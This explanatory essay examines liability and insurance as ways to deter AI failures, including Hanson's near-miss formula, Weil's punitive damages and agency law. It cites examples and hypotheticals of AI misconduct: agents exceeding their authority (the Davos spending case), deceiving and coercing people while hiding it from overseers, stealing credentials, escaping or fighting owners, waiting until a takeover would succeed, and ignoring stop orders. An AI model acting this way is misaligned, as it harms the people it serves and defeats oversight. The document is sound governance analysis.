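Car insurance works partly because most crashes are independent. With 100,000 drivers who each have a 5% chance of a claim, the total will be between about 4,860 and 5,140 in 95% of years. If all the cars ran the same software, and each year there was a 5% chance of a fault that made every car crash, the average would still be 5,000 claims a year. But most years would have none, and a bad year would have 100,000, which would cost $600 million. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system in a factory, which could approve a whole defective production run and cause thousands of identical claims at once.

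Insurers also have few past AI losses to work from. Even if an AI system completes 3,000 tasks without a wrongful deletion, its true rate could be as high as one per thousand tasks. If each deletion costs $200,000, the expected loss per task could be anywhere from almost nothing to $200. An insurer will find few customers if it charges enough to cover the $200, but it may go bankrupt if it charges very little.

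### Harm larger than the company

Some harms are too large for the company that causes them to pay for. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm:

expected harm = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

expected liability = 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The firm can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to pay for only 1% of the harm. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would save society far more than it cost, but it would save the firm only $100 million in expected liability, leaving the firm $400 million worse off.

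A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court awards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses whether AI companies will be judgment-proof and whether they are too big to fail. A company that expects a government rescue has even less reason to fear a lawsuit.

### Hanson's charge for near misses

Hanson proposed a partial remedy in *Foom Liability* (2023). Foom, in which one AI system suddenly overpowers everyone, requires many things to go wrong together, so he expects many near misses for every catastrophe. For example, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the abilities to do much damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would also have a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

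He suggests strict liability, compulsory insurance and this formula for damages:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed amount above zero and F is a multiplier above one, both of which lawmakers would choose. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
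- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

Suppose M is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is 2. The owner pays $11 million if none of the conditions are met, $88 million if three are, and about $2.8 billion if all eight are. Hanson later suggested that most of the extra money should go to a much wider group than the victims, so that victims don't profit from being harmed.

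Nobody can sue after human extinction, but Hanson's charge applies to smaller failures of the same kind, whose victims are alive and have suffered an actual loss. For example, an agent that steals credentials while its owner isn't watching does limited damage today, but the same theft and inattention could contribute to a much worse failure.

This answer depends on near misses coming first. A system able to judge its own chances might wait until it was likely to succeed, as an army officer planning a coup might. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes foom much more seriously than Hanson does, but he said of the proposal that if it applied worldwide, "I could see it actually helping".

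Courts would also have to decide how many of the conditions were met. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's systems clearly acted as agents and took other people's property. Lawyers could argue about whether the monitoring was negligent, the range of tasks was wide, and deception contributed to the harm. N could therefore be from two to five, and with the same invented figures, OpenAI would owe between $44 million and $352 million.

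Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. A sympathetic reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious AI companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. For the firm with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, $100 billion of cover would cost at least $1 billion. The $500 million safeguard would then be worth buying if the insurer could verify that it worked and lowered the premium accordingly. But the premium would still reflect only a tenth of the expected harm.

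### Weil's punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, makes a similar proposal but tries to calculate the right amount of damages. He would have courts add punitive damages when a system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives another $20 million.

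A $2 billion award gives the right incentive only if nearly every deployment that carries this risk leads to such a case. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which would bankrupt many developers. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if warning incidents are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do less to prevent large ones.

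American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the actual harm. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

The harder problem is justifying the 0.2% estimate. If the court accepted 0.02% instead, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk relies at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is a good defence against people who prefer regulation, but the court would still have to settle on a number. Hanson's formula doesn't require an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but lawmakers would have to choose its two parameters with little to guide them.

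### The nuclear industry's pool

The United States took a different approach to nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must buy insurance up to a limit, and the law caps their liability. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the reactors must each contribute up to a fixed amount. The public bears the risk of any harm above the cap.

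The AI governance writers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil disagrees. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can rely on rules to prevent the harm that liability doesn't cover. Nobody knows how to make AI systems safe regardless of their ability, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

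An insurance pool gives each member a reason to worry about the others' safety, which ordinary liability doesn't. But it needs enough members. If a hundred reactors each contribute $150 million, the pool holds $15 billion. Five AI developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to match that. If they all used similar methods, one failure might also be a sign that others were coming.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

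A court has to decide who is responsible before anyone pays. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

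This was overreach, which the law has long dealt with in human agents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that an agent's actual authority includes what the principal asked for and what the agent can reasonably infer from it. An assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning can probably choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, but few people would infer permission to spend $31,000 from a request for meetings.

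Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal must honour an unauthorised deal if the principal's own conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that this already makes businesses responsible for their chatbots' promises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for inaccurate advice from its chatbot.

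Human agents who exceed their authority can lose their pay or have to honour the deal themselves. Desai and Riedl point out that such penalties don't discipline software. An AI agent can't owe anyone a duty either, so the duty has to fall on a person or company, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) suggests placing this duty on whoever was best able to prevent the harm and can pay for it. He would also adapt the rule that makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. But that rule covers only foreseeable harm, and he doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

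Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work because they control how the work is done. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that a company may lack this control over an autonomous AI system. If courts accepted that as a defence, companies could escape liability by supervising their AI systems less. California has partly prevented this with a law known as AB 316, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on its autonomy alone as a defence. But the law doesn't specify how to divide damages among several defendants.

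Yao's proposed division of liability closely matches the difference between overreach and defection. If the agent chose an unauthorised way to pursue the user's goal, as in Davos, the developer or the company that deployed it may have to pay for omitting a spending cap or a confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority shares the blame. If the agent substituted a goal of its own, the user owes nothing and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Courts would use the agent's log to tell the cases apart, and could hold missing records against whoever was responsible for keeping them.

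Another proposal compares a runaway agent to an escaped animal. English law makes the keeper of a dangerous species strictly liable, but liability for other animals depends partly on whether the keeper knew of the danger. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that the owner of an agent with no history of dangerous behaviour might therefore not be liable.

Most ideas for using liability and insurance to prevent control failures are scholars' proposals. In April 2026 the law firm Venable reported in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* that American courts had not settled whether a company is responsible when its AI agent goes beyond its instructions. At an early stage of *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent, the court indicated that an agent's access to a website may be unauthorised if the site forbids it, even when the user told the agent to go there.

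### AI insurance in 2026

Most business insurance policies used not to mention AI, so AI losses fell under ordinary cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

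Lyons considers the exclusions a rational response to uncertainty but expects them to cause disputes. The exclusions define generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses, including computer code. That would probably cover a coding agent, but if an engineer copies ten lines of AI-written code into a brake controller and the brakes fail two years later, an insurer and a car maker could disagree about whether the crash arose out of generative AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that policies that still don't mention AI may also lead to disputes.

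Some new companies want to fill the gap. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This resembles the discount for drivers who install a recording device, and it could produce the loss data that insurers lack. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, enough to pay for fifty wrongful deletions at $200,000 each.

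Lawmakers are also making claims easier to bring or prove. The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, and must be implemented by 9 December 2026, according to the online overview *AI Agentic Governance*. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would require consumer agents to have documented, limited and revocable authorisation from their users and to keep records of their actions, according to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* in The Regulatory Review. Such records would help a court decide whether an agent had exceeded its authority.

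### What a price depends on

Liability works best at discouraging accidents and overreach that victims notice, that someone can trace to a company, and whose damages the company or its insurer can afford. It works less well against an agent that hides the damage, and it doesn't protect against a successful coup. It can discourage a catastrophe only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller failures that come first.

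Even for failures an insurer can afford to cover, it needs to define precisely what it is insuring. Suppose a company buys insurance that pays up to $5 million per event, with a deductible of $100,000 per event. Forty copies of its agent then ignore an order to stop, and each destroys a different customer's database, causing a $1 million loss each time. The insurer pays $5 million if this counts as one event, but $36 million if it counts as forty, because it then pays $900,000 for each database.

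The policy could define an event as any breach of the company's five-minute limit for stopping the agent, with breaches by copies that received the same order counted as one event. A court could use the logs to decide whether an event had occurred. The insurer could start to price the coverage before any real losses, because regular stopping drills would show how often the agent fails to stop in time.
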